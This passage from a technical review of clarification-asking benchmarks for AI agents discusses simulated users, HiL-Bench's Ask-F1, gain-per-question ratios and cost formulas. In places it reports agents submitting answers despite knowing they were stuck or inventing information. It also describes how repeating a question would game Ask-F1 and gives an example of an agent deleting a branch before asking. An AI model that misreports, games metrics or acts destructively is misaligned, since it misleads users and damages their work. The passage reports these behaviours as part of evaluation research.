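Most tests that do provide answers use a simulated user, and the main design choice is how much it reveals. The strictest kind recognizes only questions the designer registered in advance. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), each ambiguous request has one registered question. The simulated user gives the prepared answer if the agent's question means the same thing, and otherwise replies "irrelevant". This makes replies consistent but rejects good questions that the designer did not foresee. Suppose the registered question for the order server is whether to reject empty orders. An agent that asks whether any other program sends them on purpose would learn nothing, though a real user's answer could settle whether to reject them.

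A more flexible simulated user is a language model that is given the missing facts and may answer only from them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built one that answers in one sentence from background information and dismisses any question the information doesn't cover. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reveals only details that precisely match the question and deflects other questions without giving clues.

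Designers need to check that the model obeys these limits. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found that only 0.7 percent of its simulated user's replies leaked the final answer. Invented details can be a bigger problem. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 percent of replies added details that were not in the task, and 9 percent contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory reply averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. The tasks in those cases may have been harder anyway, but a wrong answer from the simulated user can make a sensible question look harmful.

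Even a simulated user that stays within the facts needs a rule for how specific a question must be before it reveals a detail. An audit in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that agents asked specifically for only 15 to 18 percent of the details they received and named just the topic for another 81 to 83 percent. A stricter simulated user would have withheld many of the details in the second group, and the same questions would have looked much less useful.

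The simulated user in Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark by Tang and colleagues, answers only questions about a specific object, such as when vehicle 1 must return. It gives no useful reply to "Any other constraints?", because otherwise an agent could collect every fact with one question. But a real dispatcher might well respond to that question by mentioning that vehicle 1 must return early, so the rule can make an agent's questions look less effective than they would be in practice.

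### Calibrating the simulated user on people

Tang and colleagues compared an ordinary simulated user, given the facts and a single prompt, with people playing the same role. The people wrote 321 replies in 79 sessions. The simulated user and the people differed most when replying to incorrect plans. People left out the fact needed to correct the plan 43 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the simulated user.

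A simulated user who volunteers too much information hides an agent's failure to ask questions. Suppose an agent guesses that the server should reject empty orders and submits its fix. The simulated user replies that the server should return an empty receipt, because a partner's monitoring program sends those orders. The agent corrects the code and passes the test without having asked anything. If the user had said only "that's wrong", the agent would have had to ask or guess again.

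The final result can therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent asked. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, and 98 percent of its first plans were unworkable. After at most two rejections, that share fell to 58 percent. Tang and colleagues judge asking by the first plan, before the agent has received any feedback, and report the final plan as a measure of recovery.

They also used the human sessions to build a calibrated simulated user called CalOp. For each turn, a program chooses a type of reaction and a reply length as often as people did. One call to a language model then selects the relevant facts, and another writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style. CalOp omitted the correcting fact 48 percent of the time, close to the human figure. Across 11 measures of how it replied, it differed from people about half as much, on average, as the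 ordinary simulated user did. About 1 percent of its answers were wrong or invented.

More lifelike replies did not consistently make the tasks harder or easier. On 24 tasks, with one run each, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 16 unworkable first plans with CalOp and 14 with the ordinary simulated user, but it ended with 20 optimal plans with CalOp and 17 with the ordinary user. The human figures may not reflect how real users behave, because the participants were not experts and worked from notes. Someone who needed the plan that morning might explain the mistake more readily.

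Other studies have also found that simulated users are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more complete information at the start and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. If the user supplies the details up front, the agent has few chances to fail by not asking. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

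The model that plays the user also affects agents' scores. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing this model shifted agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with real users, simulated users made agents look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. A team comparing two agents should therefore use the same simulated user for both, then repeat the comparison with a different model as the user and with at least a few real people.

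### When in a task an answer still helps

An agent can ask the right question too late. To measure this, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* switched off the ask tool and inserted the missing information at five points in the run, from 10 to 90 percent of the average number of steps the agent took with a complete request. The experiment used 84 incomplete versions of tasks and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows some of the results for a missing goal and for missing input, such as which data to use. Each cell gives the average chance of solving the task at least once in three attempts.

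| What was missing | Known from the start | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal almost immediately did nearly as well as those that had it from the start. When they learned it 30 percent of the way through, most of the benefit was gone and they succeeded 50 percent of the time. Learning about the input helped less, but that benefit shrank more gradually with delay. An agent with the wrong file can sometimes replace it and keep the rest of its work, while one with the wrong goal may do everything wrong from the first step.

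On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better with the information than without it even when it arrived at the 90 percent point, so the paper's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none does not hold there. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks were also so short that all five insertion points fell on the first step, which makes timing look less important on that benchmark.

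The paper argues that models ask too late about goals, because on average GPT-5.2 first asked 43 percent of the way through a session and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. But those sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where supplying a missing goal made no clear difference at any point. The models may still have asked too late, though the evidence for that comes from other tasks.

Asking immediately also has a drawback, because the agent may ask for something it would have found in the files a few steps later. *ASPI*, a benchmark of attacks that use malicious text, shows that waiting for an answer can also expose an agent to such text. A test should therefore record when the agent asked each question and what it had already changed. An agent that deletes a branch and then asks which branch the user meant has asked about the right missing detail, but too late to prevent the damage.

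## Scoring questions against a list of known gaps

Suppose the server request lacks four details: what to do with empty orders, how to word the error message, where to log the rejection and whether to alert anyone. A test that records only whether an agent asked a question would give the same score to an agent that asks about all four, one that asks about the first and guesses the rest, and one that asks only which programming language the server uses. To tell these agents apart, a test designer has to list the gaps in each task and check every question against the list.

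Some tests report precision and recall without a list of known gaps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares each task's ambiguity label with whether the agent asked a question. Recall is then 100 percent minus the missed-ask rate, and precision is the share of runs with questions in which the task was labeled ambiguous. These scores describe whole tasks, so the resulting F1 is not comparable with an F1 for individual questions. If half the tasks are ambiguous, an agent that always asks gets a task-level F1 of 67 percent.

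### Gap recall, question precision and Ask-F1

In HiL-Bench, published in April 2026, Elfeki and colleagues score individual questions with two ratios and their harmonic mean:

gap recall = gaps resolved / known gaps

question precision = relevant questions / questions asked

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A question is relevant if it targets a gap on the list. Low recall points to under-asking and low precision to over-asking. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of a task's five gaps. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 percent, and its precision is 4/50, or 8 percent. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5 percent. The ordinary average would be 44 percent, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower ratio, so an agent can't get a high score by asking an excessive number of questions.

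The formula has a loophole, because a second question about the same gap also counts as relevant. An agent that asks one good question and nine irrelevant ones has a precision of 10 percent. If it then repeats the good question nine times, its precision rises to 10/19, or 53 percent, although it has learned nothing new. The published results show no sign of such repetition. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task, of which 54.3 percent, or 2.4, were relevant, and it resolved 61.2 percent of an average of 4.0 gaps, which is also 2.4. Anyone who tunes an agent to raise this score should count only the first question that resolves each gap.

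### How HiL-Bench builds its list of gaps

HiL-Bench has 150 coding tasks adapted from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks adapted from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent writes a database query to answer a question in plain English. Annotators with expertise in each field removed or obscured information until each task had three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. For every gap, they recorded a description, the exact answer and several ways in which an agent might ask about it. Each gap had to meet seven criteria:

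1. It could plausibly arise in real work.
2. The result is wrong or unusable if the gap stays open.
3. It has a single, exact answer.
4. The agent can't find the answer by guessing or by a long search.
5. Its answer does not reveal the answer to another gap.
6. Its answer appears nowhere in the files, data or instructions.
7. It fits the task well enough that a reasonable engineer might think of it.

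Whether to reject an empty order or return a receipt would probably fail the fourth criterion, since an agent that picks at random is right half the time. The exact wording of the error message would pass. Elfeki and colleagues also exclude details with a common default, such as three retries. These criteria make the ambiguity labels unusually firm, but they leave out the harder decisions, in which the agent has a fairly good guess and must judge whether a question is still worth asking.

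The researchers then tested each task on several models. A task qualified only if the models passed it no more than 5 percent of the time without the ask tool, and at least one model passed it close to 90 percent of the time when given every answer. Each task also went through five or six rounds of human review.

Most of the gaps appear only after the agent has started work. A question about "overcrowded" schools may look complete until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of the word and no column that records it. Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ask tool and the descriptions of the database tasks, but no access to the databases or the business documents. Its gap recall fell from 61 to 11 percent. Recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself. An agent that had to ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss most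 of these gaps.

Llama 3.3 70B plays the user. It gives the recorded answer if a question targets a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". On a sample that people had labeled, 97 percent of the questions it accepted were valid, and it accepted 91 percent of the valid ones. If it rejects valid questions at random, an agent that asks one valid question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only 69 percent of the time (0.91⁴). In the other cases, the agent would have to rephrase at least one question, which would lower its precision even though its original questions were valid.

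### Results for newer models

By early December 2026, the best models were solving most of the tasks in HiL-Bench. On Elfeki and colleagues' leaderboard for the benchmark, Muse Wonder scored 79.7 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and Grok 4.7 76.0. The best score in the original results was 24 percent. These figures appear to be pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts, because GPT-5.4's leaderboard score of 9.7 percent is close to its pass@3 of 9 percent in the paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 34.

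Muse Wonder, which has to decide when to ask, now solves about as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the paper when given all the missing information. The paper's conclusion that frontier models recover only a fraction of the performance they reach with full information is therefore out of date.

It is less clear how much of the rise comes from better questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 percent on the leaderboard but 24 percent in the paper, so the test or the way Scale runs it may have changed. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. Newer models may also be able to infer answers that the models used to select the tasks could not. Running the newer models without the ask tool would show how many tasks they can solve by inference or memory.

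Pass@3 is also unaffected by irrelevant questions. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents, reports both precision and recall. Its 130 tasks all concern one invented user, and the agent can read a history of 3,051 things this user has done. If the user writes "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the history shows which restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the size of the party. Recall is the share of details known only to the user that the agent asks for. Precision is the share of the agent's requests that obtain a new detail of this kind, so it falls when the agent repeats a question or asks one that the history answers.

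| Model | Recall | Precision | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 65.8% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.9% | 77.1% | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 15.9% | 75.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.6% | 70.6% | 30.0% |

These five models, and two Qwen models with recalls of 21 and 26 percent, asked for fewer than half of the details they needed. The precision figures are less certain because some are based on very few questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, sent the user only about ten messages in the whole test.

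The recall figures probably overstate under-asking a little. Kimi K3 asked for 15.9 percent of the user-only details but got 39.3 percent of them right. The two percentages are averaged differently, but the difference is large enough to suggest that agents could guess some details, even though Ning and colleagues tried to choose values that differed from each app's default.

### The original HiL-Bench results

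Elfeki and colleagues first tested four models in SWE-agent, an open-source harness. The first two columns of figures give pass@3.

| Model | All answers supplied | Had to ask | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
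| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

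Every model did far worse when it had to find the gaps itself. The drop looks especially steep because each task has several gaps, and an agent has to resolve all of them to solve it. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 61.2 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36 percent of the time, which is close to its actual pass@3 of 39.3 percent. The same calculation gives far too low a figure for GPT-5.4, probably because the gaps it resolved were concentrated in a few easier tasks.

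A model with a higher Ask-F1 does not always solve more tasks. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but the highest pass@3, at 9.4 percent, although that is only 14 tasks. Its irrelevant questions lowered its precision but did not affect its code.

Gemini and Claude had lower recall on coding tasks than on database tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that coding agents fall back on common engineering practice, whereas an undefined business term is easier to recognize as a gap. The two GPT models had slightly higher recall on coding, so this explanation doesn't fit all four models.

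### How the GPT, Claude and Gemini models failed

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. Its labels were almost perfectly consistent when it repeated the task, but the researchers compared them with human judgments only on samples.

The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. On the database tasks without the ask tool, 76 to 88 percent of their reasoning failures came from a false belief that they then applied consistently. In one run, the business documents stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to find places with "stable economic conditions". Having the ask tool changed little, because the models rarely saw a gap to ask about.

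Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using up to five times as much text as the other models, and often never ran the decisive query. Elfeki and colleagues also describe it as unusually likely to recognize that it was stuck and submit an answer anyway. They cite its "alignment" failures (runs in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or invented information), of which 45 percent, or 9 of 20, followed this pattern. The agent had no way to ask questions in any of those runs. When it had the ask tool, the pattern accounted for 8 of 20 alignment failures for Claude, 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini. With numbers this small, the evidence that Claude differs from the others is weak.

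Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, and nearly two-thirds of them matched no gap. Even so, the ask tool reduced its failures in using other tools. Wrong calls fell from 19 to 14, and runs in which Gemini never made the crucial call fell from 28 to 3. Wrong calls therefore made up a larger share of the remaining failures, 82 percent instead of 38, which Elfeki and colleagues interpret as Gemini acting more but mostly incorrectly. On coding tasks, where Gemini asked fewer questions, the ask tool brought no such improvement.

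Later results count against the conclusion by Elfeki and colleagues that each model family has its own stable pattern of failure. GPT-5.5, which they added in an update, resolved 55 percent of the gaps in the coding tasks, twice as many as GPT-5.4. Its combined Ask-F1 of 53 percent was the highest of the ten models in that update. The harness also affects results. GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 29 percent in SWE-agent, but only 7 percent when Trinh and colleagues ran it on HiL-Bench tasks in Codex with the default settings. Any pattern of failure therefore describes one version of a model in one harness.

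### Tasks with no gaps

Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent also asks questions when a request is complete. A developer could raise an agent's Ask-F1 by training it to expect three to five gaps in every request, and the score would not reflect the harm to users who had supplied everything. Ask-F1 is also undefined for a single complete task, because recall would be zero divided by zero.

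One remedy is to pool questions from all tasks before calculating precision. Ning and colleagues do this with a set of tasks, 41.5 percent of which need no question. Suppose 60 of an agent's 80 questions on incomplete tasks are relevant, for a precision of 75 percent. If the agent also asks 40 questions on complete tasks, its pooled precision falls to 60/120, or 50 percent. Pooled precision doesn't separate irrelevant questions on complete tasks from those on incomplete ones, so the designer should still report the false-ask rate on complete control tasks.

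Elfeki and colleagues are wrong to write that "no prior metric penalizes over-asking". Vijayvargiya and colleagues published false-ask rates in 2025, and Ning and colleagues point out that Ask-before-Plan, a benchmark from 2024, penalized unnecessary questions as well as missed ones. Ask-F1 adds a penalty for each irrelevant question on an incomplete task. In the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, an agent that asked 50 questions about an incomplete issue would have counted as correct, just like one that asked a single good question. A team needs both a false-ask rate and Ask-F1 because they measure different kinds of over-asking.

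### Questions that are not on the list

HiL-Bench's simulated user answers only questions about listed gaps, so a reasonable question about anything else lowers the agent's precision. The simulated user also rejects questions that name a topic without identifying a specific gap, and it answers at most one gap per question. An agent that asks about two gaps in one sentence has to ask again, even though combining them might save a real user time.

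These rules make low precision hard to interpret. On coding tasks, about 3.5 of the 4.7 questions Claude Opus 4.6 asked per task matched no gap on the list. Some were probably needless, but others may have concerned real choices the annotators had not foreseen. In *PersonaCUABench*, only 24 percent of the agents' questions were about omitted requirements, so their precision under HiL-Bench's rule would be 24 percent, even though many of the other questions were confirmations the user had requested.

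Gap recall can also overstate an agent's performance, because it counts a gap as resolved once the agent receives the answer, even if the agent doesn't use it. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in 14 of 20 cases when the task was to take an action, but in only 10 of 33 when the task was to find information. The simulated user may have caused some of those failures by giving wrong answers.

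### Choosing the weight of precision and recall

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is itself a judgment about how bad the two errors are. The F-beta score makes that judgment explicit:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is Ask-F1. A β of 2 favors recall, and a β of 0.5 favors precision. Applied to the database results of two models from the HiL-Bench table, the three versions give different rankings:

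| Model | Precision | Recall | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 42.5% | 32.1% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.6% | 59.2% | 38.7% | 44.5% | 52.3% |

GPT-5.4 is ahead only when precision is weighted more than recall. In HiL-Bench, a single unresolved gap spoils the result, which is a good reason to choose a β above 1, which gives recall more weight.

But no value of β directly expresses how the time users spend answering questions compares with the time they lose to unresolved gaps. Gemini asked 4.9 more questions per task than GPT-5.4 and resolved 1.5 more gaps, which is about 3.4 extra questions for each extra gap resolved. If each question takes the user 5 minutes, each extra gap takes about 17 minutes to resolve, and Gemini is the better choice when leaving a gap open would lose the user more than 17 minutes.

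Ask-F1 also sets a lower standard for questions from weak agents than from strong ones. As long as no question repeats an earlier one, another question raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a gap is more than about half the current Ask-F1. A question with a 20 percent chance of success therefore raises the expected score of an agent at 30 percent but lowers that of an agent at 80 percent. The user's time and the harm of an open gap are the same in both cases, so tuning a weak agent to maximize Ask-F1 may push it toward questions that are unlikely to help.

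## Combining question burden and errors in one score

A team can put both errors on one scale by estimating the loss an agent causes its user per task. To make this estimate, the team needs the share of tasks that are incomplete, the agent's two error rates, the loss from a wrong guess, and the loss from a question.

### Cost per task

With *p*, *F* and *M* as before, the agent misses an ask on a share *p* × *M* of all tasks. It asks on *p* × (1 − *M*) of them with good reason and on (1 − *p*) × *F* without. If *L* is the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question, as in the rule for a single question, then

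cost per task = *p* × *M* × *L* + [*p* × (1 − *M*) + (1 − *p*) × *F*] × *c*.

The bracket includes justified questions because the user has to answer those too.

Two of the three prompts that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 3.5 make a good example. Under the neutral prompt, its false-ask rate was 0 and its missed-ask rate 81 percent. Under moderate encouragement to ask, the rates were 24 and 9 percent. If half of all tasks are incomplete, the costs are:

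| Prompt | Missed asks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 × 0.81 × *L* = 0.405*L* | 0.5 × 0.19 × *c* = 0.095*c* |
| Moderate | 0.5 × 0.09 × *L* = 0.045*L* | (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.24) × *c* = 0.575*c* |

The moderate prompt cuts the penalty for wrong guesses by 0.36*L* and adds 0.48*c* for questions, so it scores better when *L* is more than 0.48/0.36, or about 1.3, times *c*. If only 5 percent of tasks are incomplete, it cuts 0.036*L* and adds 0.264*c*, so it scores better only when a wrong guess is more than about 7.3 times as bad as a question.

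For any two prompts, if the second has the lower missed-ask rate, it is cheaper when

*L* / *c* > 1 + [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (rise in false-ask rate) / (fall in missed-ask rate).

The 1 is the justified question that replaces each missed ask, and the rest is the number of extra false asks for each missed ask prevented. In this example, the false-ask rate rises by 24 points and the missed-ask rate falls by 72, so the last fraction is 24/72, or one third. The break-even is 4 questions if 10% of tasks are incomplete and 34 if 1% are.

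In the order server example, a wrong guess adds 60 minutes and a question adds 5, a ratio of 12. At that ratio, the moderate prompt adds less time than the neutral prompt whenever more than about 3 percent of tasks are incomplete, but it may still not be the best policy. With half the tasks incomplete, the moderate prompt adds 5.6 minutes per task and the neutral prompt adds 24.8, while an agent that asked one question on every task would add only 5. With 5 percent incomplete, the moderate prompt adds 1.6 minutes, less than the neutral prompt (2.5), never asking (3) or always asking (5). A comparison of two prompts should therefore also include an agent that never asks and one that always asks.

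### How much the simplifications matter

The formula relies on three assumptions that are not quite true: an agent asks only one question in each run where it asks, every answer prevents the loss, and every failure to ask when needed leads to a wrong guess. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked an average of 3.8 questions per issue when a prompt required it to ask. Even with answers, it recovered at most about 80 percent of the success it had with the full issue. Agents that guess instead of asking are also sometimes right.

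Suppose a run in which the agent asks contains *k* questions, a guess made without asking is wrong with probability *e*, and asking prevents a share *h* of those errors. If these values are the same for both prompts, the break-even ratio is multiplied by *k* / (*e* × *h*).

| Assumptions | Break-even, half incomplete | Break-even, 5% incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| One question, every guess wrong, every answer helps | 1.3 | 7.3 |
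| 3.8 questions per asking run | 5.1 | 28 |
| Also, half of guesses right and a fifth of answers no help | 12.7 | 70 |

The last row's values for *e* and *h* are invented but not extreme, and they reverse the earlier conclusion. At the order server's ratio of 12, the neutral prompt now does slightly better if half the tasks are incomplete and much better if 5 percent are. The middle row may overstate the burden of questions, because several questions in one message interrupt the user only once. A team using the formula should measure *k*, *e* and *h* on its own tasks.

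The penalty for a question can also depend on whether the user thinks it was worth asking. If a needless question carries twice the penalty of a justified one, the simple break-evens rise from 1.3 to 1.7 and from 7.3 to 13.7. The increase is larger when incomplete tasks are rare, because most of the extra questions are then needless.

### LHAW's gain per question

Pu and colleagues instead run agents on incomplete tasks with and without a tool for asking questions, then divide the rise in success by the number of questions asked. They introduced this "gain per question" because some models recovered their performance with few questions while others needed many. Success is measured by pass@3, and each model attempts each of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks three times, for 300 runs per model.

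| Model on MCP-Atlas | Success without asking | Gain from asking, in points | Questions (approximate) | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 32 | 484 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 32 | 185 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 31 | 207 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 26 | 162 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 21 | 139 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in 280 runs, averaging 1.73 per run, or about 484 in total. Claude Opus 4.5 asked questions in 188 runs, averaging 1.10 per run, or about 207 in total. The two models gained almost the same amount, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. GPT-5.2 therefore ties for first place in total gain but comes last in gain per question. The top of the gain-per-question ranking is less certain, because another table in the paper lists a gain of 31 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which would make it the most efficient of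 the five models.

Neither ranking identifies the agent that solves the most tasks. With the ask tool, Opus 4.5 solved 78 percent of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 solved 71 percent, but Sonnet 4.5 is ahead on both measures of gain because it started lower and had more room to improve. An agent that infers missing details without help will score lower on any measure of gain than one that has to ask for them.

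Inverting the ratio gives a break-even point, the number of questions a model asked for each additional task it solved. This was about 15 for GPT-5.2 and about 7 for Opus 4.5. If solving a task is worth more than 15 questions to the user, both models did better by asking questions than by asking none. These figures count questions from all three attempts at each task, so they do not apply directly to a product that makes one attempt.

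### Why a ratio can favor the wrong agent

Suppose one agent asks a single question across 100 incomplete tasks and solves one more task as a result, a gain of 1 point per question. Another asks 50 questions and solves 40 more tasks, a gain of 0.8 points per question. The first agent has the better ratio, but it leaves 39 more tasks unsolved to save 49 questions. In the order server example, where each question takes the user 5 minutes and each failure takes 60, the user saves 245 minutes of answering but loses 2,340 minutes to failures.

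LHAW's results on TheAgentCompany show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro asked questions in only 18 percent of its runs and gained 4.8 points. Its gain per question was 0.24, the highest published figure for any model on the three benchmarks. GPT-5.2 asked in 87 percent of runs and its gain per question was 0.04, but it gained more in total (6.5 points) and solved more tasks with the tool (40 percent, against 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro). The ratios for this benchmark are also hard to reproduce. With three runs per task, the published asking rates would give Gemini 3 Pro a gain per question of about 0.10 instead of 0.24, which is still the highest on this benchmark.

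The ratio is also unstable when a model asks few questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash asked none, but its checkpoint pass rate was 7.0 percentage points higher with the ask tool than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.9 points with about 33 questions, which gave it the benchmark's best checkpoint gain per question, 0.15. Since Gemini 3 Flash gained more without asking anything, Sonnet 4.5's lead could easily be noise.

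The ratio tends to improve when the same agents ask fewer questions. In the customer-service tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents earned 3.2 points of reward per unit of burden with unlimited questions, 3.9 with a budget of three questions, 4.7 with two and 5.8 with one. Their total reward fell at every step, from 49.4 to 42.3. The ratio rises because agents generally ask their most useful questions first. A developer who tuned an agent to maximize gain per question would keep cutting questions that were still worth asking.

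The ratio does show large differences in skill. With unlimited questions, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 earned more than 7 points per unit of burden, while the other six models earned at most 3.3. In telecoms, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. GPT-6-Astra would therefore rank higher whatever weight a score gave to questions.

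### Measuring the prices in minutes

The most direct approach is to measure both question burden and errors in minutes of the user's time. For errors, a team can record how long users spend finding and fixing the results of a wrong guess. Ordinary sessions contain plenty of corrections to examine. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, and users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts. Many of those corrections will have had nothing to do with missing information, so a person would have to pick out the ones a question could have prevented.

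A team can estimate the burden of a question by measuring how long people take to answer it. *Beyond Labels* (2026) does this for a different kind of question, in which people rank or select items to help train a model. It fits a line that predicts the answer time from the type of question and the number of items, though individual times varied substantially around the line. A similar model for an agent's questions would give a useful average, but it would leave out the time the user needs to get back to other work.

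The score should count delay separately from the time the user spends on a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* assigns separate penalties to notifying the user, to the user's answer and to each period in which the task remains unfinished. Suppose a question takes 5 minutes of the user's time and holds up the order server fix for an hour, and the user would give 10 minutes to have the fix an hour sooner. The question's total burden is then 15 minutes. If the agent has an hour of other work to do on the task while it waits, the burden is only 5 minutes because the question doesn't delay the fix.

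The penalty for a question also depends on what else is waiting for the user. When several agents share one person, a question from one can delay an answer that another needs more urgently. The paper proves that no ranking of questions based on each task separately is always optimal. In its 864 simulated cases, the average loss was 18 to 31 percent lower under a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other than under three standard rules for when to ask. A fixed penalty per question is therefore only a rough approximation for someone who supervises many agents.

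### Questions can change how carefully people check

Answering time may not capture all of the burden that questions place on users. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Each person then reviewed three prepared answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

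| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted faulty decisions more often when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about (60 percent) than when it was elsewhere (43 percent). Perhaps they assumed the assistant had handled that part properly.

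Suppose a fifth of an agent's results contain an unrelated fault that takes up 60 minutes of the user's time if it slips through. If asking a question raises acceptance by 13 percentage points, missed faults take up an average of 0.2 × 0.13 × 60 ≈ 1.6 more minutes, while quicker review saves about half a minute. The net increase of about one minute would matter little for a question that takes 5 minutes to answer, but it could double the total time spent on one that takes a minute.

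The 13 points may overstate the harm. The answers reflected the preferences people had just given, which is a good reason to accept them more often, and people did accept more of the correct ones. When requesting changes, people described a smaller share of the faults after questions (30 percent against 38), but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the result counts against the assumption that an answer can only help.

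### Asking people what they would trade

If a team can't measure minutes, it can ask users how many needless questions they would accept to avoid one wrong result. An answer of 10 sets *L* at 10 times *c*. Users may find it easier to compare two records of the same task, one with three questions and a correct result and the other with no questions and an hour of rework. The team can then vary the number of questions to find when users switch their preference.

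Stated preferences are limited because users can report only the problems they notice. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant, although they let more faults through.

Pu and colleagues left calibrating the burden of interruptions to future work, and Zhang and colleagues have come closest to doing it. Zhang's group checked its units of burden by having two annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations. In the half of the pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators judged the one with more units of burden more tiring 75 percent of the time. Nearly all of this agreement came from how useful the questions were judged to be. The questions' word count predicted the annotators' choices only 57 percent of the time, little better than chance.

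When two conversations had different numbers of questions, the annotators found the one with more questions more tiring overall in only 62.5 percent of judgments. The number of questions is therefore a crude measure of burden, which supports penalizing needless questions more heavily. But the annotators read finished conversations rather than being interrupted at work, and Zhang and colleagues state that their units do not measure time. There still seems to be no tested estimate, in minutes, of the burden of an agent's question.

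### Curves for when nobody agrees on a price

Without an agreed price, a team can calculate the result for a range of them. Dividing the cost per task by *c* leaves only the ratio *L* / *c*, and each agent's cost becomes a straight line. The line starts at the share of tasks on which the agent asks and rises with the share on which it misses an ask. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 5 percent of tasks incomplete and the original simplifications, the cost of 100 tasks, measured in questions, is:

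| Cost of a wrong guess, in questions | Never ask | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
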